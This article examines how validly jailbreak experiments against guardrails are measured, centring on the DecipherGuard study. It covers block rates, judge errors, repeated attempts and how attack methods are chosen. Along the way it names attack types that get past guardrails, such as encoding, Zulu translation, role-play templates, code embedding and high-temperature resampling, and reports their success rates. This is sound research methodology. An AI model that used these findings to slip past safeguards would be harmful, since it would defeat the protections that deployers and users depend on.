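# Threats to construct, internal and external validity in guardrail jailbreak experiments

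## What a guardrail experiment measures and the three kinds of validity

A guardrail is a separate classifier that screens a language model's prompts or responses and blocks those it flags as unsafe. Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a company that builds a service on someone else's model has little say in that training. A guardrail lets the company add its own check. Some guardrails, such as OpenAI Moderation, are commercial services that the company calls over the internet. Others, such as Meta's Llama Guard, have open weights, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines.

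A jailbreak attack is a way of rewriting a plain harmful request, called the base prompt, so that a safeguard fails to stop it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write an attack as a transformation τ that turns a base prompt P into a new prompt P′. Some transformations encode or translate the request to hide its wording. Others wrap it in a role-play or in instructions that discourage refusal, or embed it in programming code. The disguise helps the attacker only if the model behind the guardrail can still recover the request.

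To test a guardrail, researchers send it many attack prompts and count how many it blocks. The count is rarely disputed, but readers want to use it to draw broader conclusions, such as that one guardrail is better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this inference to one drawn from a clinical trial. In their example, 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new drug is better is about patients nobody has observed. The survival rate in that wider population is the estimand, the quantity that the measured rate is meant to estimate. A guardrail's block rate also has an estimand, but papers seldom specify the population of attacks it refers to.

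### The DecipherGuard study

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect customer-service chatbots like those that Transurban, an Australian toll-road company, uses for payments and account management. The researchers wanted a guardrail that runs locally because customer messages could not leave the company's control. They built on Llama Guard 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Llama Guard receives the user's prompt inside a template of instructions and generates a short text that begins with "safe" or "unsafe". Its original training data were in English and contained no jailbreak attacks, so Yang and colleagues made one addition to address each gap.

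The first is a deciphering layer, ordinary program code that runs before the classifier. It checks the prompt for three disguises (a standard text encoding, a letter-shifting cipher and translation into Zulu), reverses any it detects, and passes the recovered English to Llama Guard.

The second addition is fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. Adjusting all eight billion parameters takes more computing power than most organisations have to spare, so Yang and colleagues used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A layer's weights form a matrix, W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

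W_new = W_pretrained + AB

W has h rows and h columns, A has h rows and r columns, and B has r rows and h columns, where the experimenter picks a small rank r. The study used h = 4,096 and r = 8, so W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold 65,536. Over the whole model, LoRA trained about 0.06% as many parameters as Llama Guard contains, and the training took 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards.

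Yang and colleagues took 1,879 unsafe prompts from four public benchmarks and applied ten attacks to each, which gave 18,790 attack prompts. Three of the attacks are the obfuscations that the deciphering layer can reverse, five are templates that surround the request with prepared text, and two use code. All ten work in a single message and need no feedback from the chatbot. The researchers also took 2,000 safe prompts from Alpaca, an existing collection of everyday instructions for training assistants.

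The researchers then randomly split the prompts for each attack into 10% for fine-tuning, 10% for validation (checks during development) and 80% for testing. That leaves roughly 1,900 prompts for fine-tuning and 15,000 for testing. This reverses the usual proportions in machine learning and supports the paper's case that the method needs few resources. They repeated the fine-tuning five times and reported averages.

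Every fine-tuning example was an attack prompt with the target answer "unsafe", so a model that had learned to answer "unsafe" to every prompt would have fitted the examples perfectly. Yang and colleagues expected the frozen weights to prevent this, and they used the 2,000 safe prompts to test that expectation.

### Two rates and a combined score

The defence success rate (DSR) is the share of attack prompts that the guardrail blocks, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of safe prompts that it wrongly blocks:

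DSR = attack prompts blocked / all attack prompts

FAR = safe prompts blocked / all safe prompts

Studies that attack a chatbot directly usually report the attack success rate (ASR) instead, which is the share of base prompts for which a judge (a person, rule or model) decides that an attack succeeded. The ASR is not simply 100% minus the DSR, because an attack prompt that gets past the guardrail may still fail if the chatbot refuses it or cannot interpret it.

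Before adding anything to Llama Guard, Yang and colleagues measured how far attacks weaken existing guardrails. Llama Guard blocked 81.64% of the 1,879 unmodified base prompts and 57.48% of the 18,790 attack prompts. OpenAI Moderation's block rate fell further, from 76.64% to 39.19%. On the test portion alone, Llama Guard's DSR was 57.65%, which is the figure to compare with DecipherGuard's 94.05%. Of the roughly 15,000 test prompts, Llama Guard let through about 6,400 and DecipherGuard about 900.

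A high DSR is worthless on its own, since a guardrail that blocks every message scores 100%. The study therefore combines the two rates in what it calls Overall Guardrail Performance:

combined score = √(DSR × (1 − FAR))

This is the geometric mean of the share of attacks blocked and the share of safe prompts let through. Machine-learning researchers have long used this measure where one class far outnumbers the other. If either share is zero, so is the score. For DecipherGuard, with a FAR of 1.12%, the score is √(0.9405 × 0.9888) = 0.964, and for untuned Llama Guard, with a FAR of 0.13%, it is √(0.5765 × 0.9987) = 0.759.

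| Guardrail | DSR | FAR | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecipherGuard | 94.05% | 1.12% | 96.4% |
| Llama Guard, untuned | 57.65% | 0.13% | 75.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | about 39% | 0.90% | about 62% |
| Perplexity filter | 28.67% | 26.75% | 45.8% |

The perplexity filter in the last row flags text that a small language model finds improbable.

Yang and colleagues prefer their score to the F1 score and balanced accuracy because, they argue, with some 20,000 unsafe prompts and only 2,000 safe ones, a change in false alarms would hardly affect either. This is true of F1, which pools the counts, but not of balanced accuracy, which is the plain average of the same two shares and does not depend on how many prompts lie behind each. For DecipherGuard the plain average is 96.5%, almost exactly the geometric mean. The two differ much only when one share is far lower than the other. For example,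 a guardrail that blocks everything gets 50% by the plain average and zero by the geometric mean.

Neither average accounts for how often safe and unsafe messages arrive in practice. DecipherGuard's false alarm rate is more than eight times Llama Guard's. On a service that receives 100,000 harmless messages a day, DecipherGuard would block 1,120 of them and Llama Guard 130. Yet if DecipherGuard could keep its DSR and match Llama Guard's FAR, its combined score would rise only from 96.4% to 96.9%. Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on the service, and a reader needs the DSR and FAR separately to decide.

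### Internal, external and construct validity

The vocabulary for judging such results comes from educational and social research. The psychologist Donald Campbell separated internal from external validity in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley developed the distinction in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), a handbook chapter on research into teaching. Internal validity concerned whether the treatment did "make a difference in this specific experimental instance", and they considered it the minimum needed to interpret any experiment. External validity concerned the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect would extend. They listed eight threats to internal validity. Some, such as pupils growing older or more tired between two tests, do not apply to tests of frozen software, but others do, such as a change in the measuring instrument,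 since a vendor can update a commercial moderation service halfway through a study.

Cook and Campbell expanded the scheme to four types in 1979 by adding construct validity and statistical conclusion validity. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) revised the definitions in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* and insisted that validity belongs to inferences, not to designs or methods. On that view, validity applies to each claim drawn from the DecipherGuard experiment rather than to the experiment itself. The data strongly support the claim that DecipherGuard blocked more of these 15,000 prompts than Llama Guard did, but give weaker support to the claim that DecipherGuard resists jailbreak attacks.

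A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is said to measure. DSR counts blocks, but researchers use it to measure how well a guardrail recognises disguised harmful requests. The perplexity filter shows how a guardrail can block such a request without recognising the harm in it. It blocked 15.86% of the base prompts and 28.67% of the attack prompts, so by DSR it defends better against attacks than against plain harmful requests. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the small language model inside the filter assigns low probability to encoded or translated text. The filter reacts to the disguise, and would presumably react the same way to a harmless message in the same encoding.

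An experiment has internal validity if the claimed cause produced the observed difference. DecipherGuard beat untuned Llama Guard by 36.4 percentage points on identical prompts, which rules out an easier test set as the cause. But DecipherGuard had trained on examples of all ten attack methods and Llama Guard on none, so some or all of the gap may come from familiarity with those attacks rather than from DecipherGuard's architecture.

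External validity is whether a result holds for untested attacks, prompts, models and settings. People often confuse it with realism, which methodologists call ecological validity. Privacy rules prevented Yang and colleagues from evaluating DecipherGuard on data from Transurban, a toll company. Using that data would have made the test more realistic, but a result for one toll company's customers might not hold for a bank's.

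Statistical conclusion validity, which software engineers usually shorten to conclusion validity, logically precedes these three. It concerns whether the treatment and the outcome vary together, and how strongly. Methodologists often treat reliability as part of it, and Shadish and colleagues list unreliable measures among the threats to it. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree with each other, whether or not they are right. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction, separating bias and systematic mismeasurement from sampling variation. They imagine a study that defines bad behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Repeated counts under that definition would agree perfectly but have nothing to do with safety.

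### Disputed boundaries

Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues brought the four types into software engineering, the field of the DecipherGuard study, in their textbook *Experimentation in Software Engineering*, first published in 2000. Many papers in the field now end with a section on threats to validity arranged under these headings. *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards* (2018) argues that in behavioural software engineering, the study of how people build software, the headings have often become "a quick fix at the end of papers". The headings also vary by type of study, with guidelines for case studies listing reliability where guidelines for experiments list conclusion validity.

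Authors also disagree about what goes under each heading. In *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023) divided the discussions of construct validity in 83 articles from five leading journals into 310 short segments. Three-fifths of the segments dealt with something else, most often internal validity. Of the 36 articles that defined construct validity, 24 discussed it in a way that did not fit their own definition. All 83 articles reported experiments with human participants, so the proportions may differ for papers about classifiers, and Sjøberg and Bergersen deliberately used a narrow definition that not everyone shares. Even so, a reader cannot assume that a threat is listed under the right heading.

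Reviewers are also divided. In *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering*, Mailach, Siegmund and colleagues (2026) surveyed 68 members of editorial boards and programme committees, repeating a survey from ten years earlier. The respondents knew that internal and external validity trade off against each other, but they disagreed about which to prioritise. More of them favoured external validity, several because they took it to mean a realistic setting. Answers to the repeated multiple-choice questions had not changed by a statistically significant amount since the first survey.

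The DecipherGuard paper treats the selection of its ten attacks as a matter of construct validity. There is a good argument for this, because the study tests how well a guardrail defends against "jailbreak prompts" and uses the ten attacks to represent that whole category. Sjøberg and Bergersen use the term underrepresentation for a set of examples that is too narrow for its concept. But the same ten attacks also limit how far the result generalises, which is a matter of external validity. Changes in the definition of external validity have helped to blur this boundary. In 1979 it covered only people, settings and times, but the 2002 revision extended it to variations in the treatment and the measurements, which would include a change of attack.

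The paper treats its hyperparameters (settings the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate) and its averaging over five repetitions as matters of internal validity. Strictly, variation between fine-tuning runs is a matter of reliability. If five runs with identical settings give five different DSRs, the spread shows how precisely the study has measured its effect. Averaging makes the estimate steadier but does not rule out any rival explanation for the effect. Variation between runs can still undermine a causal claim when the difference is small. It could not plausibly account for a gap of 36 points, but it might account for the 1.74 points by which the full system beats a version without the deciphering layer.

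Hyperparameters are harder to classify because the kind of validity they threaten depends on the conclusion being drawn. If the authors had tuned their own system carefully and left a trainable competitor on poor settings, the extra tuning might explain the difference in results, which would threaten internal validity. If the doubt is whether DecipherGuard would do as well with another rank or learning rate, it concerns generalisation, and the causal claim about the tested version still stands.

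It is therefore more useful to identify which inference each threat damages than to argue over which type of validity it belongs to. Shadish and colleagues then suggest asking how the threat would operate in the case at hand, whether there is evidence that it is plausible and not merely possible, and whether it pushes in the same direction as the reported effect. In the DecipherGuard study, for example, chance variation between runs could have moved the DSR of 94.05% in either direction, whereas familiarity with the ten attack methods could only have raised it.

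## Defining and judging attack success

DecipherGuard is meant to protect a chatbot, but Yang and colleagues tested it without one, so its DSR measures only the guardrail's performance. A company that deploys it wants to know whether users get harmful help, which also depends on the chatbot and on any second guardrail that checks its answers.

### Blocked prompts and prevented harm

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, count an attack as successful only if the input guardrail passes the prompt, the output guardrail passes the chatbot's answer, and a judge finds that the answer serves the harmful goal. They tested ten attacks on a set of 417 harmful requests. For each attack, they reported how often a guardrail flagged the prompt, the answer, or neither, and how often the attack succeeded with no guardrail in place.

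These rates can differ widely. With Llama 3.1 8B as the chatbot and OpenAI's moderation service as the guardrail, 25% of cases from one fictional-scenario attack passed both checks. Without the guardrail, the same attack succeeded on only 5% of requests, so at least four-fifths of the cases that passed did no harm. For an attack that hides the request in code, 76% of cases passed both checks and 38% succeeded without a guardrail. From these two figures, the whole-system success rate could be anywhere between 14% and 38%, depending on how many of the cases that passed were also ones where the attack succeeded.

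Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried could be detected by at least one guardrail, and that earlier studies of unguarded chatbots may have overstated the danger. The finding is weaker than it sounds because a company has to choose its guardrail before it knows which attack is coming.

Even the term "defence success rate" has more than one meaning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues, defines it as the relative fall in ASR once a defence is in place:

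DSR (relative) = (ASR without the defence − ASR with it) / ASR without the defence

Suppose 40 of 100 attack prompts would get harmful help from an unguarded chatbot, and a guardrail blocks 80 of the 100. The DSR is 80% by Yang and colleagues' definition. If the 20 prompts that get through are all among those 40, the ASR falls from 40% to 20% and the relative DSR is 50%. If none of the 20 are, the ASR falls to 0% and the relative DSR is 100%. Readers comparing DSRs across papers therefore have to check which quantity each paper reports.

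Like the study's perplexity filter, Perspective API blocked more prompts once they were disguised. The service, which scores text for toxic language, blocked 3.51% of the base prompts and 15.76% of the attack prompts. Yang and colleagues explain that a politely worded harmful request contains no toxic language, whereas several of the attack templates do. Perspective API was reacting to the template, and would presumably block a harmless request inside the same one.

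Testing this requires putting harmless requests through the same disguises and measuring the FAR on them. Yang and colleagues used only plain-English safe prompts, and they acknowledge that harmless encoded or foreign-language messages might set off DecipherGuard's deciphering layer. Its FAR of 1.12% therefore doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag harmless requests from a customer who writes in Zulu.

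### What an attack success rate estimates

Once an experiment includes the chatbot's answers, the researchers must decide which answers count as successes and how to add them up. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the choices that together fix the estimand behind an ASR:

- the success criterion, *s*, which specifies exactly which responses are undesirable
- the distribution of goals, meaning the population of harmful requests that the base prompts represent
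- the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge of the system
- the aggregation, the rule for turning the results of individual attempts into one result per request

For a single attempt per request, the estimand is

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)), P) = 1 ]

where P is a base prompt drawn at random from the distribution of goals, τ is the attack, and L(τ(P)) is the response of the system L to the attack prompt. The criterion *s* equals 1 when that response counts as a success. Researchers cannot observe α. They replace *s* with a judge and the distribution with a finite list of base prompts, and either substitute may be poor.

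Chouldechova and colleagues found flaws in the list of 160 requests that Chu and colleagues wrote for a large comparison of attacks. The requests were intended to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several merely asked whether the chatbot was able to do something. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those "successes" may have been proper answers.

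Two of the four benchmarks in the DecipherGuard study, CatQA and Forbidden Questions, also derive from company usage policies. This kind of guardrail study doesn't need a judge to read responses, but it assumes that every attack prompt should be blocked. If a base prompt is borderline, all ten attack prompts made from it are borderline too, and a guardrail that lets them through is counted as failing ten times.

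Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared only if their estimands are comparable and each ASR measures its estimand validly. They argue that jailbreak papers often compare ASRs with different estimands, usually because the papers aggregate results differently. This is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The name "attack success rate" is misleading because the rate normally counts requests, not individual attacks, and a request can count as a success if any one of many attempts works.

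The effect of extra attempts is easy to derive. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

Pr(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, the probability is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392.

Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed an attack that leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the chatbot samples its words. They reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG, an older attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the prompt. For their own attack, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to evaluate. GCG ran for 500 search steps but produced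 only one response for the judge to evaluate. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, by trying that many of the strings it produces during its search.

They then reran the experiment, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where sampling is most random, but the best-of-49 rate climbed steadily with temperature. The best-of-K rate can rise while the average stays the same because requests differ in difficulty. If one request in five always succeeds and the others never do, both rates are 20%. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is practically 100%. Raising the temperature gave many requests a slightly better than zero chance of success, so more of them succeeded at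 least once in 49 attempts.

An attack that makes many attempts per request should have to beat a baseline of sending the unmodified request repeatedly. Chu and colleagues gave their 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request but tried each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88%, and many had scored below 60%.

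There are reasons to discount the 83% somewhat. The judge was not the one Chu and colleagues used, and the temperature of 2.0 was far above ordinary settings. The list also included the dubious requests described above, and 31% of the requests on it had already succeeded on this model in a single attempt. But the dubious requests were in the attacks' test set too, so they do not explain why so many attacks scored lower than plain repetition.

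Aggregation also matters for guardrails. DecipherGuard always outputs its most probable answer, so an attacker gains nothing by resending the same prompt and has to change the disguise. Its DSR of 94.05% is the share of attack prompts it blocked, with ten attack prompts for each base prompt. An attacker who can try all ten methods needs only one to get through. DecipherGuard blocked 76.33% of the prompts in Zulu, so such an attacker would get past it on at least about 24% of requests, even though it misses only about 6% of attack prompts overall.

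### How judge errors change the rate

So far the judge has been perfect. A real judge makes two kinds of error, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how they combine. Let α be the true share of responses that meet the success criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those successes that it recognises. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. The judge's count then consists of recognised successes plus mistaken failures:

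expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable (α = 0.5), and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The counts below are for 1,000 responses from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR of the judge | 0.76 and 0.16 | 0.90 and 0.30 |
| True successes | 500 | 500 |
| True successes the judge recognises | 380 | 450 |
| Failures the judge calls successes | 80 | 150 |
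| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |

System B looks 14 points less safe than System A, and the whole difference comes from the judge. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so reporting it would not reveal the problem.

Researchers who know the two error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. The correction requires separate error rates for each system and each attack. It also becomes unstable as the TPR approaches the FPR, where the judge performs no better than chance.

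Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which one attack had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the ASRs were 64% and 36%.

Repeated attempts increase false positives because each failed response is another chance for the judge to err. If the judge independently mislabels each failed response as a success with probability f, it will report at least one false success in K failed attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. With f = 1% and K = 50, the judge would report a false success for about 39.5% of requests, even if the system never produced anything harmful.

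### Eight attacks under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter. They ran eight attacks with 50 harmful requests on three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) and scored the results in three ways.

The simplest judge was a keyword rule, which counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Another was a classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The last was a larger model, Qwen3 30B, following the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring rubric. It notes whether the response is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is:

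score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

A score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives each attack's ASR over 150 cases, 50 requests on each of the three models.

| Type of attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely supported languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rephrasing by a helper model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
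| Repeated rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Optimised suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Genetic search over prompts | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna responses that the scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses don't help with the request, even though they contain no refusal phrase.

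This matters for DecipherGuard because Zulu was one of the four languages in the attack and is where its deciphering layer does worst. If the chatbot behind the guardrail is as weak in Zulu as these models, most of the prompts that get through may do no harm. A chatbot with good Zulu would give the attacker much more help.

Ranking the judges from lenient to strict would oversimplify their differences. The trained classifier passed none of the fictional-scenario responses, while Qwen3 passed 37.3% of them. Qwen3's scores can't be treated as ground truth either, because Nguyen and colleagues had not checked them against human labels and had used the same model to write the persuasion prompts that it then scored highest. The eight attacks also had different numbers of attempts, so even a single judge's scores don't rank them fairly.

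The researchers tested the effect of the number of attempts separately on Vicuna, with Qwen3 as judge. In the main experiment, the fictional-scenario attack had one response per request and scored 32%, while rewriting had five parallel searches of up to five rounds each, or up to 25 responses, and scored 64%. When both had at most five responses, the fictional scenario scored 66% and rewriting 16%, reversing the ranking. The change also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain all of the reversal. Other settings can also affect scores, and scores may vary widely among variants of a single attack family.

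The rise from 32% to 66% also shows that the simple formula can overestimate success over repeated attempts. If every request had the same 32% chance of success, five attempts would give a success rate of 1 − 0.68^5, or 85%. The lower observed rate is expected when some requests are much harder than others.

In their last experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without an attack. They kept the temperature at 0.8, their software's default, so the main objection to the 83% baseline does not apply. In the main experiment, with one response per request, all three judges had scored these unmodified requests at 0% on Llama 2. With 100 responses per request, the keyword rule gave 100%, the classifier 80% and Qwen3 50%. One of the researchers read the responses and put the true figure at about 42%, by an informal, admittedly subjective standard. Some of the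 responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

Part of the increase therefore comes from the judges, but if the manual estimate is roughly right, much of it is real. A chatbot that refuses a request once may still answer it on a later attempt.

The study covers only three small models and 50 requests, so each percentage has a wide margin of error, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment. Its rates are therefore not reliable estimates for other systems. However, the difference between 96.0% and 2.7% on one attack is too large for chance to explain, and it shows that an ASR cannot be interpreted unless the judge is named.

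### Checking judges against people

The accuracy of automated judges depends heavily on which responses they score. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two datasets. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses in one dataset and 95.2% of 330 in the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT's rubric and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark also did well. JADES may have had an advantage because its developers created one of the datasets.

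Even a 3.9% false positive rate is high when an attack makes many attempts per request. At that rate, if 50 independent attempts at each request all failed, at least one would be misjudged as a success for 86% of requests.

Mu's results also show that accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. Only 73 of the 330 responses in the second dataset were successes, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would be 78% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was 85.5% accurate, but its precision (the share of its reported successes that were real) was 64.7%. These figures imply that it reported about 85 successes, of which 30 were false, and missed about 18 real ones. The resulting ASR of 26% is close to the true 22% only because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out.

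Other studies are less favourable. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that, according to a manual check, GPT-4-based judging overstated ASR by 27% on average. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. Human labellers reviewed 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed in only 1,437 cases, about 22%. The responses came from four models under five attack methods, including plain requests. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges performed little better than chance. The accuracy of HarmBench's classifier, which was 88.3% on Mu's first dataset, fell as low as 45% on one model's answers to plain requests.

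The two sets of findings can be reconciled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The near-chance accuracy it reports therefore applies to difficult cases, not to a typical batch of responses. One of the attacks also tried each request up to 10,000 times. When nearly all attempts fail, even a small FPR can produce more false successes than real ones. On one model, multiplying each attack's ASR by the judge's precision moved this attack from the highest ASR to the lowest.

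Adding more judges only partly solves the problem. In the same study, judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests but were still wrong according to the human labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found a possible reason for such shared errors. They showed 11 language models pairs of responses that were identical except that one opened with an apology, and asked which was safer. The right answer was a tie, but most of the models favoured the apologetic copy, one of them by a margin of up to 98%. Models that agreed more with people were not reliably less susceptible, and panels of models reduced the bias without removing it. Choosing between two responses is a different task from scoring one, but a judge that treats an apology as a sign of safety could easily miss a harmful answer that begins with "I'm sorry".

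Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such biases on a much larger scale. They ran ten attacks on 25 models and had two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and a StrongREJECT model, score all 5,269,564 responses. StrongREJECT gave lower ASRs throughout, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The gap between the judges varied by up to 25% between attacks and up to 24% between models, so the choice of judge could change which attack or model came out ahead. The responses had no human labels, so the comparison cannot show which judge was more accurate.

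A smaller comparison in the same paper does have human labels. Researchers at OpenAI compared the company's o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. By Beyer and colleagues' reading of the published chart, the automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, with no clear difference between the models (p ≈ 0.38). The judge underestimated the share of safe responses for both models, but more so for Claude.

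Beyer and colleagues also defend the use of automated judges. They argue that language is ambiguous, that no rule will ever cover every response, and that researchers keep improving their judges. In the meantime, they call automated judges "the only practical and scalable approach available". They are clearly right about scale, since one person spending a minute on each response would need more than forty years of full-time work to label the 5.27 million. That is a good reason to use automated judges, but researchers still need to check them, which they can do with a sample.

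### A procedure for a new experiment

Researchers should write down the success criterion before they see any responses. It should specify whether success means getting past the guardrail, avoiding a refusal, breaking a named policy or obtaining usable help, and the minimum score required. The right choice depends on the harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that instructions for a dangerous activity may have to be correct to do damage, whereas harassment is harmful in itself. The criterion should also state whether the success rate counts individual prompts or requests with at least one success.

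Researchers should use the same number of responses and the same sampling settings for every attack they compare and for the unmodified base prompts. If an attack gets five attempts, they should compare it with the plain request sent five times and with the plain request sent once. Some attacks also call helper models or run long searches, so researchers should record that extra effort and, where resources allow, report success at several budgets. They should also keep the final judge separate from any model that guided the attack.

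People should then read some of the responses. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 by hand for each new attack or defence, which takes less than two hours at a minute each. The sample should include responses that the judge called failures as well as successes, since nobody can estimate the TPR from reported successes alone. Readers who do not know which system produced a response are less likely to favour one. A hundred responses are enough to show that a judge is wrong a third of the time, but too few to confirm a difference of two or three percentage points.

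DecipherGuard let through about 900 test prompts. Yang and colleagues could send these to a chatbot like Transurban's and read 100 of the answers to estimate how many of the misses would have led to harm.

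## Choosing the attack methods

The 900 or so prompts that got past DecipherGuard came from ten attack methods, and a different ten would have produced different misses. Yang and colleagues chose those ten as a sample to represent jailbreaking in general. Researchers can't draw such a sample at random because nobody has a complete list of jailbreak attacks. New methods keep appearing, and many are never published. Researchers therefore pick attacks by judgement, and the result depends on which ones they pick and how much weight each one gets.

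If d₁ is the guardrail's DSR on the first attack and w₁ is the share of test prompts that come from it, and so on for all k attacks, then

overall DSR = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_k d_k

Yang and colleagues applied every attack to the same 1,879 base prompts, so each attack has a weight of one-tenth. Real attackers are unlikely to use the attacks equally often. A company might prefer weights that match how often its chatbot receives each attack, while a security team might care only about the attack with the lowest DSR.

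### Broad types of attack

Most attacks in the literature belong to one of five types, or combine several:

- Obfuscation attacks change how the request is written, by encoding, enciphering or translating it. A guardrail misses them if it cannot read the result.
- Template attacks leave the request readable but surround it with prepared text, such as a role for the chatbot to play.
- Code-based attacks present the request as part of a programming task.
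- Optimised attacks use a search procedure or a helper model to revise the prompt many times, keeping the changes that work.
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several messages, each of which may look harmless.

Researchers classify attacks differently. Yang and colleagues count translation into Zulu as obfuscation. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, put translation under "implicit" attacks, together with attacks that split a request into innocuous parts. *Guarding the Guardrails* sorts attacks into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and cognitive overload. A claim to cover every type of attack therefore means little unless the paper names the taxonomy it uses.

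### How researchers draw up a list

Yang and colleagues worked from two published surveys and chose common attacks that cover a range of techniques. They wanted to test the guardrail and not the chatbot's own defences, so they used only single-message attacks that need no feedback. This excludes multi-turn attacks and nearly all optimised ones.

A list of attacks taken from surveys also inherits the surveys' gaps. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that many benchmarks give no principled reason for including some attacks and omitting others. Well-publicised styles such as role-play then dominate, and less visible ones such as encoding get too little attention. If the mix changes between two releases of a benchmark, models may appear to have become safer when only the attacks have changed.

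One paper, written in preparation for a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts attacks by how they manipulate the prompt. The attacks came from a search of four scholarly databases and public code repositories, using search terms fixed in advance. The taxonomy has four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and every attack prompt belongs to exactly one mechanism. A separate rule admits attacks that suddenly attract press coverage or spread quickly among practitioners. Researchers can use the taxonomy to select attacks from each branch, and outsiders can check which branches they left empty.

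This procedure makes the choice easier to defend, but it still draws only on published attacks. The search favoured attacks with quantitative evidence of success, so it probably over-represents methods that worked well when they were new. The taxonomy also excludes multi-turn and multilingual attacks by design, which rules out translation into Zulu, the attack on which DecipherGuard does worst.

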